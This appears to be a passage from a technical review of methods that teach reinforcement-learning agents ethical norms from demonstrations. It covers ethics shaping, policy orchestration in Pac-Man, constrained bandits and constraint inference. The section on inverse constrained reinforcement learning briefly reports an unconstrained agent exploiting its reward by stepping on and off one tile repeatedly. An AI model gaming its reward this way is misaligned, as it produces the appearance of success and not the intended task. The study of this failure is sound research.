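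Wu and Lin also claim, based on the fall in total violations, that shaping reduces dangerous exploration, meaning the harm an agent does while learning. Shaping does reduce this harm, but the agent receives a penalty only after a violation, so it has to hit some cats before it learns to avoid them, which is harmless in a simulator but would be unacceptable on a road.

### What the simulated people leave untested

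Wu and Lin scored the agents on the same norms they had programmed into the simulated people, so the method's assumption that most people behave ethically was true by construction. The experiments tested the narrower question of whether an agent can learn a known rule from counts of actions, and showed that it can. This was worth checking because the agent had no other information about the rule. Wu and Lin say they wanted to focus on how strongly shaping influences the learner.

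The set-up also favours the method by giving it the correct reliability for the human records. The people in the milk task follow the rules with probability 0.95, and Wu and Lin set C, the assumed reliability of the records, to 0.95 as well. Beside a single crying baby, there is one right action and about one record in twenty is a slip, as the formula for the fitted human policy assumes. Nobody would know the true reliability for real people, and Wu and Lin report no runs in which the two values differ.

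The formula works less well beside a quiet baby, where three directions may be harmless, because it exaggerates small majorities, as it did at the street corner. Suppose 100 people leave such a cell, and 34, 32 and 29 of them take the harmless directions while 5 step on the baby. With τ_n at 0.01, the robot would lose as much reward for taking the second most popular direction as for stepping on the baby. Learning converged normally in the reported runs, which suggests that false norms like this one did little damage, but Wu and Lin did not count them.

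The experiments only lightly tested the main claimed advantage of ethics shaping, that records of unrelated activities are enough. Random walkers are the best case for this claim because they have no destinations to bias the counts, whereas real pedestrians mostly walk towards shops, stations and homes. The driving tasks did not test the claim at all, since the simulated drivers and the agent were both trying to avoid collisions.

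Wu and Lin report only the best settings for each kind of agent. The shaped agent has two extra settings, the scales c_n and c_p, so it had more chances to do well. Luck is an unlikely explanation for the results, which are averages over at least 150 runs. More worryingly, Wu and Lin don't show how much worse the method does when the scales are slightly wrong.

The plain agent was also a weak baseline, because its training included nothing about ethics. Wu and Lin tested neither IRL nor hand-written ethical rewards, so their experiments cannot show that ethics shaping is better than either.

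### Later uses of the tasks

No one appears to have published a replication of ethics shaping or a study that applies it to records of real people. Other researchers have reused the tasks with different methods.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2019) made Grab a Milk harder in a research poster, *Developing Ethical Agents via Context-Sensitive Modular Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by allowing babies to start crying at any step. The state then has to include which babies are crying as well as the robot's position. With 16 babies, each crying or quiet, there are 65,536 possible patterns for every cell, far too many to count actions in each state. Wang and colleagues instead used inverse reinforcement learning to learn one reward function per norm, together with a module that detects which norms currently apply. The computation grows with the number of norms, not the number of patterns. Their expert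 demonstrations were also computer-generated.

Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, rebuilt Driving and Rescuing, as well as Grab a Milk on an 8 by 8 grid with 11 babies. Their system, AMULED, trains an agent on the task and then fine-tunes it with feedback from a language model, which rates actions from five ethical perspectives. AMULED uses KL divergence to penalize the agent for moving away from its original task policy, whereas ethics shaping uses it to measure how far the agent's behaviour is from that of people.

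Dubey and colleagues also trained an agent on hand-written ethical rewards, the comparison missing from Wu and Lin's experiments. In the Grab a Milk task, this agent earned 1 for each crying baby and lost 1 for each sleeping one, and it did better than all the others. This weakens the case for ethics shaping, because two obvious reward values were enough to solve a version of the method's own first test problem. Ethics shaping could still be useful in tasks where, unlike in Grab a Milk, nobody can list the norms.

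Hand-written rewards did worse in the driving task. The agent received 400 points for a rescue and 20 for staying in lane. It rescued many people but changed lanes too often and had many collisions. Dubey and colleagues conclude that such rewards are hard to balance in more complex tasks. Their result shows only that one set of weights failed, and a smaller bonus for rescues might have worked better.

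The closest thing to a second test of ethics shaping used an agent that researchers trained on what they call human feedback. The agent's extra reward for an action is the probability that a "human" policy assigns to it, but this policy, too, follows rules that the researchers defined. The agent rescued about 10 people on average, with about 4 collisions. AMULED rescued more, and Dubey and co-authors reported the difference as 38.4% in a later abstract.

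Both of these agents had more collisions than the one trained on driving alone, whereas Wu and Lin found little difference. The learning algorithms and extra rewards differ too much for this to count as a failed replication, but it suggests that whether an agent can make rescues without extra collisions may depend on the details of the set-up. Dubey and colleagues propose a future study in which people rate the agents' decisions in both tasks.

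## How does policy orchestration combine a learned ethical policy with a reward-maximizing one?

Policy orchestration uses two policies and an orchestrator that picks which one acts at each step. The reward policy, π_R, comes from ordinary reinforcement learning on the task reward. The constraint policy, π_C, comes from reinforcement learning on a reward inferred from the demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

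Noothigattu and colleagues tested the method on the video game Pac-Man, with a norm against eating ghosts that they invented for the test. The norm has no moral content, but it clearly conflicts with the task, because eating ghosts earns many points.

### The game and the two policies

Pac-Man moves through a maze collecting 97 dots worth 10 points each. He loses 1 point for every step and gains 500 for clearing the maze. Colliding with a ghost loses him 500 points and ends the game. Two capsules in the maze make the ghosts "scared" for 40 frames, during which they move at half speed and Pac-Man can eat them for 200 points each. The maximum score is 2,170 points: 970 for the dots, 500 for winning and 800 for four ghosts, minus at least 100 for the steps. An agent that spares every ghost can score at most 1,370, so following the norm can lower the score by up to 800 points. In Grab a Milk,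 by contrast, the robot could spare quiet babies by choosing a different route of the same length.

The maze has far too many states for a table of Q-values, so Noothigattu and colleagues compute each Q-value as a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to the next dot and whether a collision with a scared ghost is possible. Training adjusts the weights, so experience in one corridor also changes the estimates for similar corridors. The human policy in ethics shaping doesn't generalize this way, because it keeps separate counts for every state. Over 100 games, π_R averaged 1,675.86 points, and its best score was 2,144. A game in which no ghosts are eaten cannot score above 1,370, so π_R must have eaten at least 1.5 ghosts per game on average.

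The demonstrations for π_C came from a program, as in Wu and Lin's experiments. Noothigattu and colleagues trained an agent on the game with an extra penalty of 1,000 points per ghost eaten, then made it take a random action 3% of the time to imitate human error. They recorded 100 demonstrations and ran IRL on them with four features: dots eaten, game won, ghosts eaten and game lost. They also ran IRL on 100 demonstrations by π_R to check whether it would recover the game's own reward.

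The table puts both sets of inferred weights on the same scale as the game's own rewards, whose absolute values add up to 1,210 (the L1 norm).

| Event | Game's reward | Inferred from π_R's games | Inferred from the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | +10 | +2.2 | +2.7 |
| Winning | +500 | +122 | +53 |
| Eating a ghost | +200 | +249 | −930 |
| Losing | −500 | −837 | −225 |

IRL clearly learned the norm, because the weight on ghosts changes from +249 to −930. The sizes of the weights are less reliable. In the check, the inferred weight for a ghost is twice that for a win, although the game awards two and a half times as many points for a win as for a ghost. Noothigattu and colleagues consider those weights almost equivalent to the true ones in the behaviour they lead to, which is plausible because many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. The demonstrating agent's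 net penalty for a ghost was 800 points, or 80 dots, while the inferred penalty is worth about 340 dots. The difference hardly matters for π_C, which avoids ghosts either way, but it matters when the orchestrator weighs the inferred penalty against game points.

Trained on the inferred reward, π_C averaged 1,268.52 points and ate only 0.03 ghosts per game. It plays competently because the demonstrations showed good play and the inferred reward includes dots and wins as well as ghosts. The inference was also made easier by supplying "ghosts eaten" as one of the four features, so IRL only had to determine whether eating ghosts was good or bad, and by how much.

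### Contextual bandits and Thompson sampling

The orchestrator is a contextual bandit algorithm, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts has to divide the money between trying machines and playing the one that has paid best so far. In a contextual bandit problem, the player also gets some information, called the context, before each choice among the options, called arms. For example, a doctor knows a patient's age before choosing a dose.

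Noothigattu and colleagues assume that the expected reward of each arm is a weighted sum of the numbers in the context. If *c* is the context and μ_k the unknown weights of arm *k*, the expected reward is μ_k · *c*. The algorithm estimates the weights from the steps on which it played that arm:

$$\hat\mu_k = B_k^{-1} f_k, \qquad B_k = I + \sum c\,c^{\top}, \qquad f_k = \sum c\,r.$$

This is ordinary linear regression with a small pull towards zero, which comes from the identity matrix *I*. The matrix B_k also records how much evidence the algorithm has about arm *k* in different contexts.

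Thompson sampling draws a random set of weights for each arm from a normal distribution centred on the estimate, with covariance v²B_k⁻¹, and plays the arm whose drawn weights predict the higher reward. The constant *v* sets how widely the draws spread, and the more often the algorithm has played an arm, the closer its draws stay to the estimate. The random draws let the algorithm keep trying both arms. If it always played the arm with the higher estimate, a few unlucky early results could rule out the better arm for good.

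Suppose the context is always the single number 1. The algorithm has played arm A three times for a total reward of 15 and arm B eight times for a total of 27. The estimates are 15/4 = 3.75 and 27/9 = 3. With *v* = 1, the standard deviations of the draws are 1/√4 = 0.5 and 1/√9 = 0.33. Arm B's draw is higher about 11% of the time, so the algorithm still tries it occasionally. If A really is better, that share shrinks towards zero as the evidence grows.

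### How the orchestrator is trained

The two arms in policy orchestration are π_C and π_R. Both policies are fully trained before the orchestrator's training starts, so the orchestrator only learns to choose between them.

1. Read the context from the current state. In Pac-Man it consists of a constant 1 and the distance to the nearest scared ghost.
2. Draw a set of weights for each policy and predict its reward in this context.
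3. Let the policy with the higher prediction choose the action.
4. Observe the next state s′, the game's reward r^R and the reward r^C that the IRL weights assign to the same step.
5. Blend the results into one number and use it to update the estimate for the policy that acted.

The blended number is

$$r = \lambda\big(r^C + \gamma V^C(s')\big) + (1-\lambda)\big(r^R + \gamma V^R(s')\big).$$

A designer sets λ between 0 and 1 to determine how much weight the norm gets relative to the task. At λ = 0 the orchestrator should always choose π_R, and at λ = 1 it should always choose π_C. V^R(s′) is the expected discounted total of game rewards if the agent follows π_R from the next state onwards, and V^C(s′) is the same total for inferred rewards under π_C.

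A standard bandit algorithm would use only the immediate rewards, on the assumption that one choice doesn't affect the next context. That assumption holds for a doctor choosing a patient's dose, which doesn't affect who comes in next, but not for Pac-Man, where each move determines the next position. Most moves also earn one of two immediate rewards, −1 for an empty cell or 9 for a dot. Without the next-state values, the orchestrator could not distinguish a step towards the last dots from a step into a corridor with a ghost in it.

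These values also give early warning of norm violations, because V^C(s′) falls when π_R moves the agent to a place where a violation is hard to avoid. The orchestrator can use this warning only if the context contains the information it needs to recognize such places.

A reward plus the discounted value of the next state is, on average, a Q-value. The orchestrator is therefore estimating λQ^C + (1 − λ)Q^R for whichever action each policy proposes. Call the proposals a_C and a_R. With perfect estimates, π_C would take control when

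$$\lambda\big[Q^C(s,a_C) - Q^C(s,a_R)\big] > (1-\lambda)\big[Q^R(s,a_R) - Q^R(s,a_C)\big].$$

The left side is the loss under the inferred reward from taking π_R's action, and the right side is the loss in the game from taking π_C's action, each multiplied by its weight. Noothigattu and colleagues don't write the rule in this form, but it follows from their blended reward and makes the Pac-Man results easier to understand.

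### What happened in Pac-Man

Noothigattu and colleagues trained an orchestrator for 100 games at each of many values of λ, then tested it on another 100. The behaviour changed abruptly, with the agent eating many ghosts at every λ up to 0.215 and almost none at every λ above 0.22.

For moderate values above that tipping point, the orchestrator used π_R until Pac-Man ate a capsule, switched to π_C while any ghost was scared, and returned to π_R when the effect wore off. This is consistent with the rule above. When no ghost is scared, Pac-Man can't break the norm, and the game's reward gives the remaining events larger values than the inferred reward does. A dot is worth 10 points in the game's reward and 2.7 in the inferred one, while losing subtracts 500 points in the first and 225 in the second. When a ghost is scared, the inferred penalty of 930 outweighs everything else.

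This is a sensible result, but it depended heavily on what the designers chose to let the orchestrator observe. Apart from a constant, its only context was the distance to the nearest scared ghost. Because it made a linear prediction for each policy, it could learn only a cut-off distance and which policy should act on each side of it. Designers who did not already know that the norm concerned scared ghosts would have had to supply many more features, and the orchestrator would have had to find the relevant one. Noothigattu and colleagues say that a richer context is possible and that they kept it small to demonstrate the switching.

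### Why the agent changes its behaviour at 0.22

Eating a ghost earns 200 in the game and −930 under the rescaled inferred reward. Counting only immediate rewards, the two balance when 930λ = 200(1 − λ), so the tipping point is roughly λ = 200/1130, or about 0.18.

The observed tipping point is higher, between λ = 0.215 and 0.22. At 0.215 the agent was still eating ghosts, although each one brought an immediate blended reward of −43. Noothigattu and colleagues do not explain the exact value, but the next-state values must account for much of the gap. If the penalty stays at 930, this tipping point means that the agent loses 255 to 262 game points for every ghost it spares by leaving π_C in charge, including the 200 for the ghost itself.

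An extra loss of about 60 points is plausible because Pac-Man has to take detours to avoid scared ghosts and loses a point for each extra step. The inferred reward has no time penalty, so it gives π_C little incentive to finish quickly. It also gives only 2.7 points for each dot.

Other effects complicate the estimate, and some shift it in the opposite direction. V^R is calculated as if π_R will choose every action from the next step on, so it still includes the points for later eating a ghost that π_C has just spared. With a discount factor of 0.9, eating a ghost now is worth 200 points and eating it two steps later is worth 162. Sparing it for the moment therefore seems to lose only 38 points, which on that step alone would put the balance at λ = 0.04.

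The effect is reversed on the steps before, while Pac-Man is still approaching the ghost. V^C is calculated as if π_C will choose the actions from the next step on and will turn away in time, so the approach loses almost no inferred reward but gains some game reward. The orchestrator's only input is the distance, so it has to average over all these situations. The value functions are also linear approximations. An estimate of 0.18 is about as close to the observed 0.22 as such simple arithmetic could be expected to get.

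### What the sharp switch means for setting λ

In Pac-Man, raising λ from 0 to 1 changed the agent's behaviour abruptly instead of gradually strengthening the norm. A designer who chose 0.2 to give ethics a modest influence would have got an agent that ate as many ghosts as it could.

Total violations change abruptly in this game because each ghost is worth 200 points and carries the same inferred penalty, so all ghosts stop being worth eating at the same value of λ. In a task with violations of many different values, each would have its own tipping point, and total violations would change more gradually as λ rose.

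The tipping point also depends on factors unrelated to the norm, such as the game's scoring. If each ghost were worth 400 points, the immediate rewards would balance at λ = 0.30. An agent that had behaved well at λ = 0.25 could then start eating ghosts after being retrained on the new scores, even with the same λ and demonstrations.

The scale of the inferred weights matters as much. IRL does not determine this scale, because doubling every weight produces the same behaviour, and matching the L1 norm of the game's rewards is only a convention. If Noothigattu and colleagues had scaled the weights so that losing cost 500 in both rewards, a ghost would have carried a penalty of 2,071 and the balance would have been at 0.09. Scaling them so that a dot had the same value in both would have put the balance at 0.06. A value such as λ = 0.2 can therefore be interpreted only when both scales are specified.

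In Pac-Man it is safe to set λ high. At worst, π_C plays the whole game, and the agent loses little score because π_C plays well. If the demonstrators were bad at the task, a high λ would hurt performance, and the designer would need to find the λ at which violations drop sharply. That means running the agent at several settings and counting violations, which requires someone who can recognize one. Ethics shaping has the same problem with its scales c_n and c_p. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that future work might learn λ from demonstrations.

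The norm remains a soft constraint at any λ below 1. At λ = 0.4, the value used for a video of the agent, a prize of more than 620 points would make eating a ghost worthwhile on immediate rewards alone.

### Why not use the constraint policy alone?

π_C almost never breaks the norm, but Noothigattu and colleagues give two reasons why the agent also needs π_R. Like Wu and Lin, they worry that people who respect the norm may do the task badly, and that a policy learned from them will copy their mistakes. They add that an agent that can switch between the two policies may find combinations that no demonstrator thought of, and so score higher than any demonstrator while respecting the norm.

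The Pac-Man test gives these arguments little support, because the demonstrating agent was good at the game. π_C alone scored 1,268.52 points, 93% of the 1,370 available to an agent that spares every ghost, so switching could add at most 101 points, or 8%. A better test would have used demonstrators who respected the norm but played badly, leaving more room for π_R to raise the score.

Their other argument concerns places where nobody wants to give demonstrations because the places are dangerous, hard to model or too dull to justify the expense. There, π_R can at least do the task. But it has learned nothing about the norm, so this helps only where the norm doesn't apply.

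### Why combine policies and not rewards?

Noothigattu and colleagues point out that a parameter like λ would also work if the designer combined the rewards or pooled the data. They tested neither alternative, so their experiment doesn't show which approach performs best.

In theory, a single policy trained on a weighted sum of the two rewards should perform at least as well as an orchestrated agent. The orchestrated agent is itself a policy, so it cannot collect more of that sum than the best possible policy does. It may well collect less, because each of its two component policies chooses actions as if it would also choose all the later ones.

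Capsules show how this can go wrong. A capsule earns no points, and much of its value to π_R comes from the ghosts that Pac-Man can eat afterwards. If π_R has learned to go out of its way for capsules, the orchestrated agent will make the detour and then leave the ghosts alone, because π_C takes over as soon as Pac-Man eats the capsule. The detour still has some benefit, since scared ghosts are harmless for a while, but a policy trained on the combined reward would have learned whether it was worth making without eating the ghosts.

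In a more dangerous setting, switching policies late could be harmful as well as inefficient. A delivery robot might speed down a corridor under π_R and switch to π_C only when a person steps out, too late for any policy to stop it. V^C is supposed to make the orchestrator switch earlier, but it can do so only if the context includes the robot's speed and where people tend to appear.

Combining policies has a practical advantage that Noothigattu and colleagues don't emphasize. A designer who wants a different λ can keep both policies and retrain only the orchestrator, which took 100 games to train in Pac-Man. Combining the rewards instead would require training a new policy for each λ.

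### How much does the record of switches explain?

The main advantage claimed for orchestration is transparency, which Noothigattu and colleagues, citing Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson, define as "a mechanism to expose the decision making of the robot". An orchestrated agent can provide such a mechanism by logging which policy chose each action.

Such a log helps locate faults. If Pac-Man eats a ghost while π_R is in control, the orchestrator chose the wrong policy or λ was too low. If Pac-Man eats one under π_C, the fault is in the demonstrations, the inferred reward or the training of π_C. π_C ate three ghosts in the 100 games it played without an orchestrator, so those errors must be of the second kind.

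In Pac-Man, people can also see why the orchestrator switches. Each policy has two weights, one for the constant and one for the distance to the nearest scared ghost, so anyone can work out when control will switch. This becomes harder as features are added to the context. With several hundred correlated features, the weights would be about as hard to interpret as those of any large regression.

The log does not show why the chosen policy prefers its action, and Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that the policies may not be directly interpretable. If an entry shows that π_C moved left, a reader can't tell whether it was avoiding a ghost or heading for a dot, because the inferred reward covers both. Often the two policies would make the same move, and then the entry gives no useful information about the action. Logging both proposed actions and the four Q-values behind them would be more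 informative, because it would show how much of each reward was at stake. The algorithm already has what it needs to calculate these values.

### Film recommendations and drug doses

*Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems* (Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) applies the same idea to one-off decisions. Its example is a parent who doesn't want a film service to recommend certain films to a child, even if the child would enjoy them. In a teaching phase, the agent makes choices and a teacher marks each one as allowed or forbidden. The agent then works without the teacher and learns from ratings. The teacher's labels are closer to the feedback in Griffith and colleagues' policy shaping than to demonstrations, since the teacher judges the agent's choices instead of acting.

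For every option, the agent predicts the reward and how well the option fits the constraints. It weights the reward prediction by σ and the constraint prediction by 1 − σ, then chooses the option with the highest total. At σ = 0 the agent follows only the constraints, and at σ = 1 only the reward, which is the reverse of λ. Because one choice does not affect the next, the method needs no next-state values.

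For the film test, Balakrishnan and colleagues took 100 users and 1,000 films from the MovieLens dataset and filled in missing ratings by prediction. They assigned the users random ages in line with US census figures and made up a table of which genres were forbidden for which age groups. In each round, the agent received a film and chose a user to recommend it to. The results below are for 50,000 rounds, after 100,000 teaching examples in which the agent had chosen at random. Regret is the average reward lost per round compared with the best choice.

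| σ | Average regret | Violations in 50,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.277 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.222 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.193 | 212 |
| 0.75 | 0.181 | 2,417 |
| 1 | about 0.18 | 27,654 |

An agent that knew the constraints exactly had a regret of 0.229 and no violations, so at σ = 0.25 the learning agent did just as well from examples alone. Violations rise steeply towards the end of the scale, but without the sudden flip seen in Pac-Man. One likely reason is that each user-film pair has its own rating, and so its own tipping point. The agent can also choose an option that is good on both counts without being the best on either, whereas Pac-Man's orchestrator had to take the top-ranked move of one policy or the other.

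Obeying the constraints also added little regret, because the agent could offer a film unsuitable for a twelve-year-old to other users. Raising σ from 0.75 to 1 led to about eleven times as many violations, with practically no reduction in regret.

In a second test, the agent chose a low, medium or high dose of the anticoagulant warfarin, or none. Balakrishnan and colleagues gave patients two invented characteristics at random and forbade the drug to anyone who had both. The agent earned a reward only for the correct dose, so obeying the constraint always meant losing reward. At σ = 0.25, after 50,000 teaching examples, it still broke the constraint in about 1,500 of 20,000 trials (7.5%). The same setting had produced no violations with films, so a weight that is safe in one task may not be safe in another.

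The way the agent chose actions during teaching also affected how many violations it made later. After 100,000 examples at σ = 0, it made 489 violations if it had used Thompson sampling in the teaching phase, and none if it had chosen at random. Balakrishnan and colleagues found this surprising. A plausible explanation is that Thompson sampling soon concentrates on choices the teacher has already approved, so the agent sees fewer forbidden ones.

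The same group built an interactive version, described in *Using Contextual Bandits with Behavioral Constraints for Constrained Online Movie Recommendation* (2018), which can highlight the features of a film that predict a high reward or agreement with the constraints. This explains more than a log of switches does, because it gives some of the reasons for a choice.

### Later orchestrators

Rossi and Mattei, who had worked on the Pac-Man orchestrator, returned to the problem with Glazier, Loreggia and other colleagues in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021). They replaced the bandit with three simpler ways of combining a task policy and a constrained one. The greedy method takes the action with the highest Q-value under either policy. The weighted average mixes the two policies' action probabilities and samples from the result.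 The third method uses multi-alternative decision field theory (MDFT), a psychological model of how people deliberate.

In MDFT, a person's attention switches at random between the criteria for a decision. At each moment, every option gains or loses support depending on how it compares with the others on the current criterion. Support accumulates over time, and similar options inhibit each other. Glazier and colleagues treat the two policies as the criteria and the actions as the options. A weight sets how often attention falls on each policy.

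They give an example of what MDFT adds. Suppose the task policy gives three actions probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the constrained policy gives them 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The second action is a compromise, and people tend to prefer compromises. Under any weighted average, the second action has a probability of 1/3 and the other two share the remaining 2/3, so at least one of them is always at least as likely as the compromise. MDFT can make the compromise the most likely choice. The Pac-Man orchestrator could never choose it if each policy takes its most probable action.

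Glazier and colleagues compared the methods in 100 randomly generated grid worlds, where an agent earned 10 points for reaching the goal and lost 50 for breaking a constraint. The MDFT agent took shorter routes than the weighted-average agent, violated constraints less often and incurred lower penalties. They left the bandit orchestrator out of the comparison but planned to try it later. They also had not tested whether the agents' trade-offs resemble people's, because the demonstrations came from an optimal policy and they had yet to run experiments with human decision makers.

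Their way of learning constraints removes one difficulty with λ. It infers the penalties as a correction to the task reward, so the penalties are already on the same scale as that reward and nobody has to choose a scaling convention. The designer still has to set the weight between the two policies. The learned constraints can also transfer to new grids, which Noothigattu and colleagues did not attempt.

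Glazier and colleagues also planned a system in which a "meta-cognitive" agent would choose between fast and slow decision makers. Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2021) describe such a system, called SOFAI ("SlOw and Fast AI"), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*. Fast solvers answer from past experience, and slow ones reason and search for a better solution. In *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (2022), a fast solver responds first and reports its confidence. The meta-cognitive agent then accepts the answer or calls a slow solver, depending on that confidence, the resources available and the expected reward of a correct solution.

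SOFAI has the same structure as policy orchestration, but it is used to choose how much computation to give each decision. Its arbiter can choose a solver at each step or once for a whole sequence of steps. Choosing once for a sequence lets the solver finish its plan, which would be useful in orchestration too. Pac-Man would then not fetch a capsule under one policy and ignore the ghosts under the other.

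More recent work at IBM orchestrates language models. In *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation*, Dognin, Rios and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned five copies of a model, each to follow one moral value (care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity). All five answer the user's question, and another model merges their answers according to a "moral profile", a list of numbers for how strongly the user holds each value. The profile serves the same purpose as λ, but for five values instead of one norm.

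After training, 98.2% of the loyalty agent's answers conformed to loyalty, up from 74.4%, as measured by the same classifier that provided its training reward. The merged answers overlapped more with the reference answers in a moral dialogue dataset than the other tested models' answers did. But merging loses the transparency that was the reason for combining policies, because a blended sentence can't be traced to a single agent.

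Wu, Bouneffouf and Hsu (2026) recover some of it in *Contextual Value Alignment via Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion*. (Yuanhong Wu of Fordham University is not the Wu of ethics shaping.) They also start with five agents, but split each answer into short moral claims, form pairs of claims, and score every pair on the five values. Their system combines the scores in many ways over up to six rounds, keeps the combinations that differ most from one another, and builds the final answer from the top-ranked pair. In principle, a reader could trace each claim back to the agent that made it.

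Their answers scored 0.910 on BERTScore, a measure of similarity to a reference text, compared with 0.875 for the best earlier system, by Dognin and colleagues. But randomly chosen pairs of claims scored 0.883, so part of the improvement seems to come from giving short answers, since the dataset's reference answers are usually short. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that BERTScore does not fully capture alignment with human values, and they have not yet asked people to judge the answers.

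## Can the norms behind demonstrations be inferred more reliably than by counting actions?

A designer who knows what the demonstrators were trying to achieve can infer norms more reliably. If nobody takes an action that would have helped them, a norm is a likely reason, but no norm is needed to explain why nobody takes a pointless action. Constraint inference uses this difference by taking the task reward as given and inferring what else must be forbidden or penalized for the demonstrations to make sense.

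In *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022) developed a method of this kind and criticized both ethics shaping and policy orchestration. They ran neither method, so they based their criticisms on how the two methods work.

### Which criticisms hold

Their first objection to ethics shaping is that the designer must tune its thresholds and penalties by hand. This is true because the method is defined in terms of τ_n, τ_p, c_n and c_p, as well as the reliability C.

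They also object that ethics shaping captures only norms about actions, which is partly right. It can penalize every action that leads into a forbidden place, which is how the milk robot learned to avoid quiet babies. But it cannot represent a norm about a feature, such as "any cell with a quiet baby in it", so it needs separate records for every cell.

Finally, Glazier and colleagues expect counting to find many constraints that are not real. The formula can do this, as when four records at a street corner were enough to penalize turning right. Only a head-to-head test could show how often this happens with realistic data.

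They object that policy orchestration is not guaranteed to optimize the task and the norm jointly. This also follows from how the method is built, as the Pac-Man capsule example showed, but measuring the loss would again require a test.

Their other objection, that nobody can extract the constraints or transfer them to a new setting, is too strong. In Pac-Man, the inferred reward consisted of four weights, including −930 for eating a ghost. A designer could read these weights and try them in another maze. The problem is that the inferred reward mixes the norm with the task, so transferring it would also carry over the values it gives to dots, wins and losses.

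### Finding the most likely ban

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer hard constraints, which are absolute bans. They assume that demonstrators choose trajectories at random but favour those with a high task reward:

$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)/\tau}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\xi'} e^{R(\xi')/\tau}.$$

Here ξ is a trajectory, R(ξ) is its total task reward, and τ is a temperature, as in the Boltzmann distribution. This is called the maximum-entropy model.

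A ban removes all trajectories that violate it and redistributes their probability among the rest. The demonstrators' rewards stay the same, so a ban can make the demonstrations more likely only by shrinking the normalizing constant Z. The best ban is therefore the one that removes the most probability without removing any demonstration.

Taken literally, this rule would ban everything that nobody demonstrated. Scobee and Sastry avoid that by adding one ban at a time, each on a single state, action or feature. After each addition, they measure the KL divergence of the model's predicted trajectories from the recorded ones, and they stop when a new ban would reduce the divergence by less than a chosen threshold. This search does not always find the best combination of bans, but they prove that it removes at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size.

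The pharmacy shows how this differs from counting. Suppose ten customers all queued, and that customers could also wander the aisles for ten steps before joining the line. Wandering first is worth −4.92, compared with 8 for stealing and 4.58 for queueing straight away. At τ = 2, the model without bans predicts these choices:

| Choice | Recorded customers | Predicted share | Fall in KL divergence if banned |
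|---|---|---|---|
| Queue | 10 | 15.3% | A ban would contradict the records |
| Steal | 0 | 84.6% | 1.87 |
| Wander, then queue | 0 | 0.1% | 0.009, once theft is banned |

With the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used for their main results, the algorithm would ban theft and then stop. Ethics shaping would assign the same probability to a human stealing as to a human wandering, because no demonstrator did either.

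Scobee and Sastry first tested the algorithm on a 9 by 9 grid, where an agent had to take a short route from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. From 100 computer-generated demonstrations, the algorithm correctly inferred bans on a feature, an action and several states. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predicted routes still closely matched the demonstrated ones, but many of the inferred bans were false. A close match with the demonstrations is therefore poor evidence that an algorithm has found the right norms.

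In Scobee and Sastry's second test, sixteen volunteers walked across a room around an obstacle in the middle of the floor, which the researchers divided into one-foot squares. They got the task reward by applying ordinary IRL to recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm found the obstacle, but also marked three squares that were not part of it. This is better evidence than programmed demonstrators can provide, although people avoid an obstacle for physical reasons and not because of a norm.

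The method has one serious weakness when applied to ethics. A single recorded theft would prevent the algorithm from inferring a ban on theft, because a ban must not contradict any demonstration.

### Learning bans with a neural network

Testing states one by one is impossible when the state consists of many continuous measurements. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, instead train a neural network to estimate whether each action is allowed in each state. Their method alternates between two steps:

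1. Train an agent to maximize the task reward under the current constraints.
2. Compare its trajectories with the demonstrations. Adjust the network so that it rates the demonstrators' actions as more acceptable and the agent's as less so.

Where the agent and the demonstrators behave alike, the two adjustments cancel. An extra term pushes all ratings towards "allowed", so that the network bans as little as possible. (Glazier and colleagues describe this method as greedy, which is true of Scobee and Sastry's algorithm but not of this one.)

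The cancellation is imperfect in practice. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that conflicting adjustments can slow training and cause the network to misclassify safe states.

In one test, an agent was supposed to drive around a track and earned 3 points whenever it reached a marked tile. Without constraints, it repeatedly stepped on and off one tile to collect the points, the same kind of loop that reward shaping can cause. With the learned constraints, it went around the track as the demonstrator did. Anwar and colleagues also used two simulated robots, one of them a four-legged "Ant" whose state has 113 dimensions. Both robots can move backwards more easily than forwards, but the demonstrators never went more than three units backwards. The method learned this limit and matched the demonstrators' performance.

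In the most informative test, Anwar and colleagues transferred the Ant's constraints to two other robots, a simple moving point and an Ant with two disabled legs. They compared their method with a classifier trained to tell the demonstrators' behaviour from that of an unconstrained agent, and with a variant of a well-known imitation-learning method. With constraints from either alternative, the new robots committed no violations but earned less reward than robots that ignored the constraints. The researchers conclude that the alternatives had banned too much. Only the constraints from their own method let the new robots perform as well as the demonstrators.

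This gives some indirect support to the claim that counting finds false constraints, because the classifier also learns mainly from where demonstrators do and do not go. It also shows the value of testing constraints in a new setting. On the original robots, the imitation-learning variant did as well as Anwar and colleagues' method, so its false bans went unnoticed.

### From bans to penalties

Many norms have exceptions. Glazier and colleagues give the example of breaking the speed limit in an emergency. Their method, Max Entropy Inverse Soft-Constraint IRL (MESC-IRL), therefore learns a penalty for each violation. They write the reward that explains the demonstrations as

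$$R^C = R^N - R^R.$$

R^N is the known task reward, and R^R, the residual reward, contains the unknown penalties. R^C, R^N and R^R are weighted sums of the same features φ, so R^C = R^N − R^R implies ω^C = ω^N − ω^R.

The probability of a trajectory again follows the maximum-entropy model, with an added product for the chance that each action has the recorded outcome:

$$P(\xi \mid \omega^C) \approx \frac{e^{\omega^C \cdot \phi(\xi)}}{Z(\omega^C)} \prod_t P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

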